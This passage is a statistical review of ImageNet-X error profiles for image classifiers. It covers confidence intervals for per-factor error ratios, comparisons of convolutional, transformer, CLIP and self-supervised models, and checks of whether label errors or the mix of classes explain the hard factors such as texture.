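The simplest method, the Wald interval, is the observed error rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It is unreliable when the group is small or the rate is close to 0 or 1. For a model that gets 0 of 10 photographs wrong, the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model never fails on such photographs. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of disagreement between clinical models, found in simulations that Wald intervals contain the true value too rarely when subgroups are very small.

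*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses Wilson's interval for accuracy. The interval contains every true rate that a standard test would not reject given the observed count. For 0 mistakes in 10 photographs, it runs from 0% to 28%. Dividing both ends by the overall error rate gives an interval for the ratio of the factor's error rate to the overall rate. With 50,000 photographs, the uncertainty of the overall rate is negligible, at least for a rare factor.

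| Top factor | Mistakes | Error rate, 95% interval | Error ratio, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 95 of 283 | 28% to 39% | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| Object blocking | 27 of 80 | 24% to 45% | 1.5 to 2.8 |

The transformer does worse than average on both factors, but the intervals overlap too much to rank one above the other. Measuring a ratio near 2 to within 0.25 takes about 520 photographs at this model's accuracy, and only eight of the sixteen top factors have that many. For a model with 91% accuracy, it would take about 1,100 because the model makes fewer mistakes, so the same test set gives less precise profiles as models improve.

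An analyst who tests sixteen factors at the 5% level should also expect an occasional false alarm. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies the Bonferroni correction, which for sixteen tests requires a p-value below 0.05/16, or about 0.003. At that level the interval for object blocking widens to 1.3 to 3.1, which still excludes 1. Crossing the sixteen factors with the 17 class groups gives 272 combinations, of which about 14 would appear significant at an uncorrected 5% level by chance alone. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing a model's performance across subgroups, reports an interval with every figure, and its documentation warns that the subgroups formed by such combinations become numerous and very small.

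Dropping the smallest groups helps only if the threshold is high enough. Gustafson and colleagues excluded factors that annotators had selected for five or fewer photographs. A factor with six photographs would pass that cutoff, but if a model gets two of them wrong, the Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 10% to 70%.

Another approach is to pull noisy results towards a prediction based on all the groups. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) does this with an empirical Bayes method that combines each subgroup's own result with a regression estimate, giving the subgroup's result more weight when the subgroup is large. Its intervals were consistently narrower than those from the subgroups' own data and still contained the true value about as often as they should. This could help with the 272 combinations, but sixteen factors alone provide little to base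 a prediction on, and pulling their results together would make a truly unusual factor look more ordinary.

The bootstrap is a better way to check whether two models differ on a factor than comparing their separate intervals, which ignores that both models were tested on the same photographs. It draws 50,000 photographs at random from the set, allowing repeats, calculates both models' ratios on that draw and takes the difference. After about a thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

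### The released package

The *imagenet-x* package calculates a model's error profile from its predictions. The basic installation only loads the labels, and a longer one adds the plotting code and the tool that loads photographs. The analyst runs a model on the validation photographs and saves a CSV file with columns for the file name, predicted class and predicted probability. `get_factor_accuracies` takes a folder of these files and returns the accuracy for each factor, and `error_ratio` turns the accuracies into ratios, where 1 is average. `plots.model_comparison` draws the profiles of several models side by side.

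A PyTorch dataset class returns each photograph with its sixteen labels, and a linked notebook runs a full evaluation of a small network, ResNet-18. The code on the Facebook Research project page loads the validation labels with `load_annotations(partition="val")`.

The printed ratios have up to six digits, even for factors with fewer than 50 photographs, and the example output includes no counts or intervals. The analyst has to add these, for instance by joining the prediction and label files on file name and counting the photographs and mistakes for each factor.

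### What to report

For each factor, a reader needs the number of photographs, the factor accuracy, the error ratio with its interval, and the factor's share of the model's errors. The reader also needs the model's overall accuracy, because it sets the upper limit of the ratios. The transformer's entry for texture would be 283 photographs, 66% accuracy against 84% overall, an error ratio of 2.1 (1.8 to 2.5), and 1.2% of all errors.

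A second entry should give the same numbers for the all-factor labels, which mark texture in 878 photographs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues repeated their main figures with these labels and report that their conclusions hold, but some factors change rank considerably. In their plots, ordered from lowest ratio to highest, style moves from tenth with top-factor labels to fourth with all-factor labels, and brighter moves from third to tenth. Style is the top factor in only 44 photographs and brighter in only 45, so a claim about either is weak if it relies on one labelling.

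## Which factors stay hard across model families

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report that the error profile varies little between models. How far this holds across model families depends on which models they compared.

### The models behind the comparison

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report studying 2,200 models, but only 209 appear in the plots that compare factor accuracy with overall accuracy. Most of the 209 come from the ImageNet testbed, a public collection of models that other researchers assembled to study robustness. Its models are mostly convolutional, with a few vision transformers, and they differ in loss function, optimiser, other training settings and pretraining data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues added self-supervised models such as DINO and SimCLR.

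The paper doesn't itemise the other 1,990 or so models. They are probably copies of ResNet-50, trained many times with different settings for an experiment on data augmentation. If so, about nine in ten of the 2,200 models share one architecture, and anyone repeating the claim about model families should cite 209 models instead.

The models fall into four groups: supervised on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, supervised on more data, self-supervised, and trained with a robustness intervention such as CutMix. These groups mix convolutional networks and transformers, and there are so few transformers that a weakness specific to them would barely change a group's average. The evidence on architecture comes from a handful of individual models in the appendix.

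Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used the Alexander-Govern test to check, for each factor, whether the four groups have the same average error ratio. The test compares group means without assuming that the groups are equally spread out. Some factors gave p-values above 0.05, and they call the differences on the others minor. A high p-value doesn't prove that the groups are alike, since one group may have had too few models for the test to detect a difference. The test also treats every model as an independent observation, although many models in such a collection are closely related, for example the same network trained with another loss function.

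### Accuracy on a factor follows overall accuracy

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on one factor against its overall accuracy. A model lies on the diagonal if the two accuracies are equal, meaning the factor is no harder for it than average. The points line up closely, so models with similar overall accuracy also have similar accuracy on each factor, whichever group they belong to.

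Accuracy on a common factor follows overall accuracy partly because that factor accounts for many of the photographs. Pose is the top factor in 30% of them, so accuracy on pose makes up a large part of overall accuracy. Texture is the top factor in only 283 photographs, and getting all of them right instead of all wrong would change a model's overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. If accuracy on texture still follows overall accuracy from about 40% to more than 80%, that pattern comes from the models rather than from texture's share of the test set.

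They judged the fit by eye and gave no figure for how far models stray from the common line. A more demanding test would fit a curve through all the models and measure how far each family lies above or below it on average. If convolutional networks were especially weak on texture, they would lie below transformers of the same overall accuracy. This test would also avoid a drawback of the error ratio, whose upper limit depends on the model's accuracy.

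### Which factors are hard

The third column of the table gives the three lists that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues drew up from the scatter plots. The ranks come from their plots of average error ratios for the four groups. Rank 1 is the factor with the highest ratio.

| Factor | Photographs (top factor) | Reading of the scatter plots | Rank, top-factor labels | Rank, all-factor labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
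| Texture | 283 | Hard | 1 | 2 |
| Subcategory | 586 | Hard | 2 | 1 |
| Object blocking | 80 | Hard | 3 | 6 |
| Person blocking | 60 | Closed by the best models | 4 | 4 |
| Multiple objects | 41 | Hard | 5 | 3 |
| Shape | 675 | Hard | 6 | 5 |
| Style | 44 | Closed by the best models | 7 | 13 |
| Smaller | 1,449 | Not listed | 8 | 9 |
| Darker | 123 | Easy | 9 | 8 |
| Larger | 151 | Easy | 10 | 11 |
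| Colour | 6,138 | Easy | 11 | 10 |
| Background | 14,743 | Easy | 12 | 14 |
| Partial view | 640 | Easy | 13 | 12 |
| Brighter | 45 | Easy | 14 | 7 |
| Pattern | 5,938 | Easy | 15 | 15 |
| Pose | 15,031 | Easy | 16 | 16 |

The same six factors rank as the hardest under both labellings. This is good evidence for a stable set of hard factors, because the two labellings cover very different photographs. The multiple objects factor, for instance, applies to 41 photographs under top-factor labels and 1,837 under all-factor labels. The order within the six changes, so the evidence that any one of them is the hardest is weaker.

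Person blocking is the exception, because it is fourth in both rankings but also on the list of gaps that the best models have closed. Both can be true if only the strongest models have closed the gap, since the rankings also average over weaker ones. But with 60 photographs, it is hard to be sure. A model with 90% overall accuracy would be expected to get six of them wrong if person blocking were no harder than average, and twelve if its error ratio were 2. The evidence that the gap has closed is therefore a difference of about six photographs per model. For style, with 44 photographs, the difference is four or five.

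Models can also do worse than average on factors from the easy list. The vision transformer from the last section has error ratios of 1.15 for colour and 1.09 for background, both slightly worse than average. Darker is on the easy list too, but according to the appendix, both ResNet-50 and ViT fail on it more often than average. Pose and pattern are the only common factors on which the transformer does clearly better than average.

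The factor "smaller" appears on none of the three lists. It covers 1,449 photographs, nearly as many as the five hard factors together (1,665), and the transformer's error ratio for it is 1.64. It may be the most important factor in the table for someone whose camera is far from the objects.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT and found the same general error profile in both. The two models differed most on texture, multiple objects and style. The error ratio for texture was 2.48 for the ResNet-50 and 2.1 for the ViT.

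The two models perform very differently on the photographs themselves, even though those two numbers are similar. If ResNet-50 has its usual accuracy of about 76%, it gets 60% of the 283 texture photographs wrong, or about 168. The transformer, at 84% accuracy, gets about 95 wrong. Most of that improvement comes from higher overall accuracy, because a model with the transformer's overall error rate of 16% and ResNet-50's ratio of 2.48 would get about 112 wrong. Higher overall accuracy therefore accounts for 56 of the 73 avoided mistakes, and the transformer's lower ratio accounts for the other 17.

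The 17 can't be attributed to the architecture alone, because this ViT was trained on the full ImageNet (ImageNet-21k). A fairer test would train both networks on the same images.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also compared three ResNets (with 50, 101 and 152 layers) with three sizes of ViT. The transformers did better mainly on partial view, darker and multiple objects. A ResNet averages its final features over all positions in the picture before it chooses a class, which blends the features of a spoon with those of the cup beside it. They suggest that the transformers may do better on multiple objects because they don't average features this way. The idea is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by changing how a ResNet combines its features.

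### Supervised and self-supervised models

DINO, a self-supervised transformer, and the supervised ViT have nearly the same profile. Both do worst on three class groups: vessels, snakes and commodities (clothing and household appliances). One of the larger differences between them is on snakes cut off by the edge of the picture, where DINO has an excess of +1.76 and ViT has +0.81.

The two convolutional networks differ more. The self-supervised SimCLR has lower ratios than the supervised ResNet-50 for multiple objects, style and darker. The excess for multiple objects is +1.03 for ResNet-50 and +0.22 for SimCLR, one of the biggest gaps between any two models in the study, but it comes from only 41 photographs. If the networks have their usual accuracies of about 76% and 69%, ResNet-50 gets 20 of the 41 wrong and SimCLR 15 or 16. That difference of four or five photographs accounts for part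 of the gap, and the rest arises because SimCLR's mistakes are divided by a higher overall error rate.

Style and darker have 44 and 123 photographs, so all three differences together are based on 208 photographs, or 0.4% of the validation set. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues think colour jitter, the random recolouring of training pictures, probably caused the difference between the two networks. If so, the difference comes from augmentation, which SimCLR uses heavily, and not from learning without labels.

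For each of four class groups, the table lists a factor that has the highest error ratio within that group, or ties for the highest, in all four models.

| Class group | Hardest factor | ViT | DINO | ResNet-50 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vessels | Object blocking | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Commodities | Style | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Furniture | Darker | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Food | Texture | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

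In these groups, the hardest factor depends on the kind of object and hardly at all on the model. An engineer who works with furniture should worry about dark photographs first, even though darker is ninth in the overall ranking. The table is based on small numbers of photographs, however. ViT's accuracy on commodities is 73%, so its error ratio there can't exceed 3.7. Its ratio for style is 3.5, which means it misclassified nearly all of the commodity photographs marked for style, and there are at most 44 of those. When four models agree on a cell like this, they may be failing on the same few pictures.

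SimCLR has the lowest ratio in every row, but it is probably also the least accurate of the four, and lower accuracy reduces the maximum ratio a model can have. Across the whole comparison, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues describe self-supervised models as slightly more robust on seven factors, including texture, subcategory and object blocking. A reader would need to know whether those models were also less accurate before accepting that conclusion.

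### Size and depth

Making a model bigger changes its profile differently in different families. In EfficientNet the ratios grow with size, as the last section described, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that most ratios fall as ResNets get deeper. Most ratios can fall at once because those factors are rare, so a tiny rise for a common factor such as pose or background is enough to balance them.

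Object blocking is the exception, and its ratio gets considerably worse with depth. As with EfficientNet, the ratio could rise even if the larger networks failed on no more photographs. For example, if ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 both got the same 40 of the 80 object-blocking photographs wrong, the ratio would rise from 2.08 to 2.27 because the overall error rate fell from 24% to 22%.

### More data and robustness interventions

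Models trained on more data are more accurate on every factor. Their error ratios are similar to those of other models, except that they do relatively better on person blocking. In the scatter plots, more training data moves a model further along the common line.

More surprisingly, robustness interventions didn't significantly improve factor accuracy. This result concerns finished models from the testbed, which differ in many ways besides the intervention, so it can't show how a particular intervention affects a particular network. Controlled training runs are better for that.

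Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on training data and augmentation and put less weight on architecture and learning method. The comparison supports only part of this advice. More data raises accuracy on the hard photographs, but a better architecture would too, because factor accuracy follows overall accuracy. A larger training set also did no more than a different architecture to remove the extra difficulty of texture or occlusion.

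### A matched comparison of four models

Many comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers put an old ResNet against a newer transformer with a better training recipe. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) avoided this in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* by comparing two matched pairs of models. Each pair has a ConvNeXt (89 million parameters), a modern convolutional design that matches the accuracy of transformers, and a ViT of nearly the same size (87 million).

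The supervised ViT and ConvNeXt were trained on ImageNet-21K and then on the usual 1,000 classes, and both reach 85.5% accuracy. The CLIP pair was trained on 400 million captioned web pictures, with no ImageNet training, and reaches 67.0% (ViT) and 66.3% (ConvNeXt). Accuracy is equal or nearly equal within each pair, so it can't explain a difference in ratios between ConvNeXt and ViT.

Vishniakov and colleagues found few such differences. The supervised ConvNeXt and ViT diverge only on style and person blocking. The CLIP versions diverge on multiple objects and style, where ConvNeXt's ratio is higher, and on darker, where ViT's is higher. Texture has the highest ratio for all four models, and subcategory, shape, smaller, object blocking and person blocking also have high ratios for all four.

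Five of the top six factors in the earlier ranking are also hard here. "Smaller", which the earlier lists left out, replaces "multiple objects". "Person blocking" is hard even for the models with 85.5% accuracy, which counts against the claim that the best models had closed the gap on this factor.

The differences between architectures are hard to interpret because Vishniakov and colleagues don't specify which label file they used. They define factor accuracy as accuracy on all images where "the factor was highlighted", which sounds like all-factor labels but could also describe top-factor labels. With top-factor labels, the four factors on which ConvNeXt and ViT diverge have only 41 to 123 photographs each, so chance could easily produce the differences. The differences would deserve more attention with all-factor labels, which give multiple objects 1,837 photographs and style 574.

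### How much flatter CLIP's profile is

Vishniakov and colleagues also report that the CLIP models have lower error ratios than the supervised ones, especially on the factors shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darker. They call this a significant advantage and think CLIP's more diverse training data is the likely reason. But they note that the ratios are relative to overall accuracy, which differs by about 18 points between the two kinds of model.

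A model's overall error rate limits how high its ratio can go. A supervised model with an overall error rate of 14.5% can have a ratio as high as 6.9, while a CLIP model with an error rate of 33% can't go above 3.0. A model with a lower ratio can still make more mistakes on a factor. Suppose the supervised ViT has a ratio of 2 on some factor, so it gets 29% of those photographs wrong. The CLIP ViT would need a ratio below 0.88 to do better, which means the factor would have to be easier than average for it.

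Vishniakov and colleagues' appendix gives an average error ratio for each model at several sizes. They don't explain how they averaged, but if these are plain averages over the sixteen factors, multiplying each by the model's overall error rate gives the model's average error rate across the factors. The last column of the table is the difference between that rate and the overall one.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Average ratio | Limit on the ratio | Average error on a factor | Gap in points |
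|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, base | 85.5% | 1.45 | 6.9 | 21.0% | 6.5 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, base | 85.5% | 1.43 | 6.9 | 20.7% | 6.2 |
| CLIP ViT, base | 67.0% | 1.19 | 3.0 | 39.3% | 6.3 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt, base | 66.3% | 1.23 | 3.0 | 41.5% | 7.8 |
| Supervised ViT, huge | 87.2% | 1.50 | 7.8 | 19.2% | 6.4 |
| Supervised ConvNeXt, huge | 87.0% | 1.50 | 7.7 | 19.5% | 6.5 |
| CLIP ViT, huge | 77.3% | 1.31 | 4.4 | 29.7% | 7.0 |
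| CLIP ConvNeXt, huge | 78.6% | 1.32 | 4.7 | 28.2% | 6.8 |

The base CLIP models make about twice as many mistakes on the average factor as the supervised models. They have no advantage when the drop is measured in percentage points, because every model in the table does about 6 to 8 points worse on the average factor than overall.

The odds ratio, a third way to compare them, has no upper limit. It divides the odds of a mistake on photographs with the factor by the odds on all photographs. Calculated from the averages in the table, it is about 1.57 for the supervised base ViT and 1.31 for the CLIP one, and about 1.54 and 1.39 for the corresponding ConvNeXts. CLIP's profile is still flatter by this measure, so the limit on the error ratio doesn't explain the whole difference.

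It is harder to tell whether the flatter profile comes from CLIP training or from lower accuracy. Vishniakov and colleagues conclude that the training method largely determines the result on ImageNet-X. But their most accurate CLIP model reaches 78.6% and their least accurate supervised model 82.9%, so they have no CLIP and supervised models of equal accuracy to compare.

The CLIP models' ratios rise with accuracy, from 1.19 to 1.31 for ViT and from 1.23 to 1.32 for ConvNeXt. Extending those trends linearly to 85.5% accuracy gives about 1.41 and 1.37, close to the supervised models' 1.45 and 1.43. This would suggest that accuracy accounts for most of the difference between the CLIP and supervised models. The projection is crude, though, partly because the larger CLIP models were also trained on a bigger dataset of 2 billion images.

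Low accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee a flat profile. ResNet-50, a supervised model, is about as accurate as the huge CLIP models, yet its texture ratio of 2.48 is higher than that of the more accurate ViT. The ResNet-50 and CLIP results come from different studies that may have used different labels, so the direct test would be to profile ResNet-50 and the huge CLIP ViT with the same label file. Both models are public, and the test needs no training.

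A separate experiment gives stronger evidence that CLIP training makes a difference. Vishniakov and colleagues also tested their models on PUG-ImageNet, a set of rendered images of ImageNet classes that vary in factors such as pose, size and texture. At the base size, the CLIP models did worse than the supervised ones. At the huge size they did better, with 43.2% against 35.6% for ConvNeXt and 38.8% against 36.9% for ViT, even though they were 8 to 10 points behind on ImageNet photographs. These are plain accuracies, so a limit on a ratio can't explain the result. However, the scenes are rendered and the figures average over ten factors, so they don't show whether CLIP has become better at texture in particular.

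The dependence of ratios on accuracy also affects a result in the appendix of *ImageNet-X*, where Youbi Idrissi and colleagues correlated models' factor ratios with their results on harder test sets. For ObjectNet, which consists of household objects photographed in unusual positions and settings, the correlation was 0.98 with texture and 0.97 with subcategory. They hope that improving a model on the ImageNet-X factors could therefore improve it on such test sets. But in one place they describe the ObjectNet results as error ratios too. If so, they divided both quantities by the same overall error rate, and both will tend to be high for accurate models and low for inaccurate ones, so even unrelated kinds of mistake could show a strong correlation. Correlating the models' distances from the common line would avoid this.

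### Texture ratios and reliance on texture

Texture has the highest ratio in all four models, so Vishniakov and colleagues infer, as Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did, that current models have a texture bias. They also measured that bias directly, with altered pictures like the cat with elephant skin. A model's shape bias is the share of these pictures for which it chooses the class of the outline.

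The base CLIP models chose the outline 46% of the time, compared with 33% for the supervised ConvNeXt and 40% for the supervised ViT. Size made a larger difference: shape bias rose from 35% to 57% between the smallest and largest supervised ViTs, and from 46% to 67% in the CLIP ConvNeXts.

If reliance on texture made the hard factors hard, the profile should flatten as shape bias rises. The average error ratio rose instead, from 1.46 to 1.50 in the supervised ViTs and from 1.23 to 1.32 in the CLIP ConvNeXts. This isn't a strong test, because texture is only one of the sixteen factors in the average, and a drop of 0.3 in its ratio would lower the average by only 0.02. Plotting each model's texture ratio against its shape bias would be a better test. Until someone makes that plot, texture bias remains an unconfirmed explanation of the high texture ratio.

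### Newer models

The profiles here date from 2022 to 2024, and the evidence that texture is the hardest factor comes from models with up to about 85% accuracy. Later models may have different profiles. Like CLIP, SigLIP 2 learned from captions, but it has closed most of the accuracy gap with supervised models, so it would be a good candidate for the equal-accuracy comparison needed to answer the CLIP question.

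Profiling a new model with the released package takes little work once its predictions exist. Multimodal language models need an extra step because they answer in words, and the analyst has to match each answer to one of the 1,000 classes. Matching mistakes would count as model errors, and they could be more common for some factors than others. For subcategory, for instance, a model may name a more specific type than the class.

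More accurate models should have higher ratios. The supervised models in the table are 6.5 points less accurate on the average factor than they are overall. A model with 91% overall accuracy and the same gap would have an average ratio of 1.7 instead of 1.5.

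## Checking whether labels, classes or a few shared images explain the pattern

Very different models have high error ratios for texture, subcategory and occlusion, but those factors may not be the cause. Some of the photographs may have the wrong ImageNet label, so that correct answers count as errors. The photographs may also come mostly from classes that are hard for other reasons. And since researchers test all the models on the same photographs, a few dozen unusual ones could raise the same ratio for every model. An analyst can check each of these explanations using existing labels and predictions.

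### Errors in the labels

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues scored the original ImageNet labels as if they were a model's predictions. They used the ReaL labels, a second set of human labels that allows several correct answers per photograph, as the reference and calculated the original labels' accuracy on each factor. These factor accuracies coincided with those of the best models. The original labels are therefore wrong most often on the factors where models also do worst. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues call this a potential explanation for the models' weaknesses.

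This could happen in several ways. If the label on a texture photograph is wrong, a model that recognises the object is marked wrong, and the error ratio for texture comes out too high. If the training photographs have similar label errors, models may also have learned wrong labels for unusual objects. Their mistakes would then be real, and better training labels might reduce them, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues left that experiment to others. Or an object with an odd surface may be hard for both people and networks to recognise, so the wrong labels and the models' mistakes would have the same cause.

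A wrong class label can even lead an annotator to assign a factor. The annotators compared each photograph with prototypes of its labelled class, and the form had no box for "wrong label". Volkov and colleagues found a photograph labelled "pier" that shows a suspension bridge. An annotator who saw it next to three piers would probably tick "shape". The photograph would then count as evidence that models struggle with unusual shapes, even if the bridge looks like any other suspension bridge.

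Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also rescored the models against the ReaL labels, which removes mistakes caused only by a wrong original label, at least where ReaL has the right one. The table compares the order in which they plotted the factors before and after rescoring. The order seems to run from hardest to easiest, though they don't state this.

| Factor | Photographs (top factor) | Position, original labels | Position, ReaL labels |
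|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | 586 | 1 | 2 |
| Texture | 283 | 2 | 1 |
| Object blocking | 80 | 3 | 12 |
| Multiple objects | 41 | 4 | 8 |
| Shape | 675 | 5 | 3 |
| Style | 44 | 6 | 5 |
| Smaller | 1,449 | 7 | 9 |
| Person blocking | 60 | 8 | 4 |

Texture and subcategory stay at the top, so errors in the original labels are unlikely to be the main reason they are hard. Multiple objects drops four places, plausibly because a model that names the spoon instead of the cup now gets credit if both are accepted answers. Object blocking drops from third to twelfth, possibly for the same reason, since the object in front may also belong to an ImageNet class. With 80 photographs, this drop could also be partly chance, but it makes object blocking less likely than texture or subcategory to be a persistent weakness.

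### How far to trust the second labels

ReaL also has errors. Crowd workers accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed for each photograph, so any correct class that no model proposed is missing from the labels. This probably happens most often with unusual photographs.

*Hard or Mislabeled* (Guo, 2026) compared ReaL with ReImageNet, the relabelling by Volkov and colleagues, on 292 random validation photographs. Only 36% of the original labels that were wrong under ReaL were also wrong under ReImageNet, and 44% of those wrong under ReImageNet were correct under ReaL. Over the whole validation set, the two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the photographs. Guo counts 11.1% of the labels as wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL.

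ReImageNet is probably the better reference, since trained annotators labelled every photograph from scratch and drew boxes around the objects. But its seven annotators were not wildlife experts, and they saw model predictions while they worked. In a case study by Volkov and colleagues, the annotators re-examined difficult photographs on which they had disagreed with GPT-4o, and they accepted or added the model's answer about half the time. The group's earlier, partial relabelling, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), left out most of the fine-grained wildlife classes because they are hard to annotate.

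The ImageNet-X check is easy to repeat with ReImageNet. The analyst matches the two sets of labels by file name and counts the wrong original labels for each factor. This would show whether, say, a third of the texture photographs are mislabelled.

Even without that count, Guo's figures limit how much wrong labels can explain. A ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the validation photographs, and 28% of those had a wrong label. The network therefore failed on about 63% of the photographs with wrong labels and 20% of those with correct ones. Its error ratio for texture in ImageNet-X is 2.48, so it failed on about 62% of texture photographs. For wrong labels alone to explain that rate, nearly all of the 283 texture photographs would need to have one. If a third of them did, three times the usual share, the ratio would be only about 1.4. Mislabelled texture photographs might be harder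 than other mislabelled ones, but even if the network failed on every one of them, about half of the texture photographs would have to be mislabelled to produce the 62% error rate.

Wrong labels also affect model families differently. When Volkov and colleagues replaced the original labels with the new ones, accuracy rose by 5.1 points for the language model GPT-5.4, 2.6 for the image-text model SigLIP 2, 1.2 for the supervised EfficientNetV2, and 0.05 for EVA-02, the most accurate model. EfficientNetV2 went from 1.3 points ahead of SigLIP 2 to 0.2 points behind.

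Supervised models have probably learned some quirks in the original labels. On the 2,763 photographs whose single ReImageNet label contradicts the original one, SigLIP 2 predicted the new label 43% of the time, EfficientNetV2 37% and EVA-02 36%. A difference in profile between CLIP-style and supervised models could therefore come partly from the labels, so anyone comparing them should first rescore both with the new labels.

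A new test set may not have a second set of labels. Guo used two recent vision-language models as judges and counted a label as wrong when both rejected it. On ImageNet photographs that many classifiers fail on, 86% of the labels the judges rejected were wrong, and they found 68% of all the wrong labels. On ImageNet-A, they found only one of about 14 wrong labels that a human annotator had identified. Judges like these need to be checked against people on the same kind of photographs.

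### How many of the mistakes are real

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined every mistake that a vision transformer with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy made on a 20,000-photograph part of the validation set. Experts had already listed several correct answers for these photographs, and the model made 676 apparent mistakes when checked against those lists. A panel of five reviewed them and decided that about 44% were correct answers, unclear cases or photographs with a faulty label, which left 378 mistakes.

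The panel rated 40.7% of these 378 mistakes as major, meaning obviously wrong to a person who understands the classes. The claim that 40% of the best models' mistakes are real errors comes from this figure, which covers only the mistakes left after two rounds of correction. The major mistakes, about 155 in all, are 23% of the 676 apparent ones. If the model's top-1 accuracy on this part of the set is typical, it made roughly 2,000 top-1 mistakes there, and about 8% of those were major.

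An error profile counts all top-1 mistakes equally. A texture ratio of 2 could therefore come from photographs where the model confuses two nearly identical breeds or from photographs where it labels dough a jigsaw puzzle, and someone deploying the model would care much more about the second kind. The panel judged 78% of the remaining mistakes to be fine-grained confusions between similar things. It attributed only 7.9% (about 30 mistakes) to an atypical example of the class, the category closest to what the ImageNet-X factors describe. Each mistake went into only one category, though, so a fine-grained confusion may also have involved an unusual texture.

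Vasudevan and colleagues made a test set, ImageNet-M, from the 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. The best of the other models they tried got 42 right. They recommend reading the mistakes one by one, since the set is too small for ranking models. Having a panel sort mistakes is slow, and Peychev and co-authors automated the process in 2023.

Guo's experiment gives a larger sample of shared mistakes. All 66 supervised classifiers in Guo's main group, both convolutional networks and transformers, failed on the same 1,892 validation photographs. Of the 1,833 with a clear ReImageNet annotation, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11%, about 200 photographs, had a correct label and one class of object. Guo notes that Meding and colleagues had earlier found that the images all models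 get wrong are disproportionately mislabelled or impossible to classify.

Some of the shared difficulty remains after this filtering. Guo took the 5,735 photographs that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 for which both relabellings confirm that only the labelled class is present. Another 36 models from two other families, image-text models and models pretrained on very large collections, averaged 44% accuracy on these 444 photographs, although they weren't used to choose them. So some correctly labelled, unambiguous photographs are hard for several families, but they make up less than 1% of the validation set. Guo didn't match them with the ImageNet-X factors, so it is unclear whether texture and occlusion are common among them.

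### The mix of classes

Factors are spread unevenly over classes, and classes differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all pictures come from a class that a model gets wrong 40% of the time, and half from a class that it gets wrong 10% of the time, so its overall error rate is 25%. If texture makes no difference but 80% of the texture pictures come from the harder class, the model gets 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of them wrong, which gives texture an error ratio of 34/25, or 1.36.

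To correct this, the analyst matches by class, dividing by the error rate that the class mix alone would produce (34% here) instead of the overall error rate. In the second row of the table, texture does add difficulty.

| Error rate on texture pictures | Ordinary error ratio | Error rate expected from the classes | Class-matched ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 1.36 | 34% | 1.00 |
| 51% | 2.04 | 34% | 1.50 |

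For each texture photograph in ImageNet, the analyst takes the model's error rate on photographs of the same class without the texture label, then averages these rates over all the texture photographs. Leaving out the labelled photographs matters because classes are small. If a class has 50 photographs and the model gets all 5 texture photographs and 9 of the other 45 wrong, its error rate is 28% on the whole class and 20% on the other photographs. The matched ratio would be 3.6 using the first rate and 5 using the second.

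With only 50 photographs, the error rate for one class is imprecise (the standard error is about 5 points at 16% error), but averaging over many classes removes most of this imprecision. Matching is harder for pose with all-factor labels, because in some classes hardly any photographs will lack the label.

It's hard to guess which way the correction will go. Photographs of dogs carry the pose label more often than others, and the ViT that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues profiled gets 24% of them wrong, compared with 16% of all photographs, which raises its ratio for pose. But photographs of commodities carry the pose label less often than others, and the ViT gets 27% of them wrong, which lowers the ratio.

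Differences between class groups can't explain the whole texture ratio. ViT's worst group is vessels, with an error rate of 33%. If every texture photograph showed a vessel and texture had no effect, the ratio would be 33/16, or 2.06, close to the 2.1 that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues report. That is a rough upper limit, because texture photographs come from many groups. Differences between single classes could explain more of the ratio, because a model can do little better than guess between near-synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook".

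### Profiles within class groups

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues calculated error ratios within each of the 17 class groups. This partly matches the photographs by class, because a food photograph marked for texture is compared only with other food photographs. They published the four highest and four lowest ratios for each group, and the table counts how often five of the factors appear in ViT's lists.

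| Factor | Photographs (top factor) | Groups where it is among the four hardest | Its ratios in those groups | Groups listing it with a ratio of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subcategory | 586 | 13 of 17 | 1.3 to 4.6 | 0 |
| Darker | 123 | 11 of 17 | 1.6 to 7.1 | 1 |
| Texture | 283 | 8 of 17 | 1.7 to 5.2 | 4 |
| Smaller | 1,449 | 7 of 17 | 1.6 to 2.7 | 0 |
| Object blocking | 80 | 7 of 17 | 2.0 to 3.4 | 2 |

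Subcategory is the most consistent factor. It is among the hardest in 13 groups, as different as birds, furniture and food, so one difficult group can't explain its high overall ratio. Texture is hard in eight groups but has a ratio of 0 in four others, where ViT made no mistakes on texture photographs. The 283 texture photographs average about 17 per group across 17 groups, and some groups probably have only one or two. Darker has even fewer photographs, and such small samples easily produce the extreme ratios that put a factor on these lists.

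The profiles still differ between groups in ways that matter for particular uses. For snakes, as for vessels, occlusion is a main weakness, with a ratio of 3.4 for both kinds of blocking. For commodities, neither kind is among the four hardest factors.

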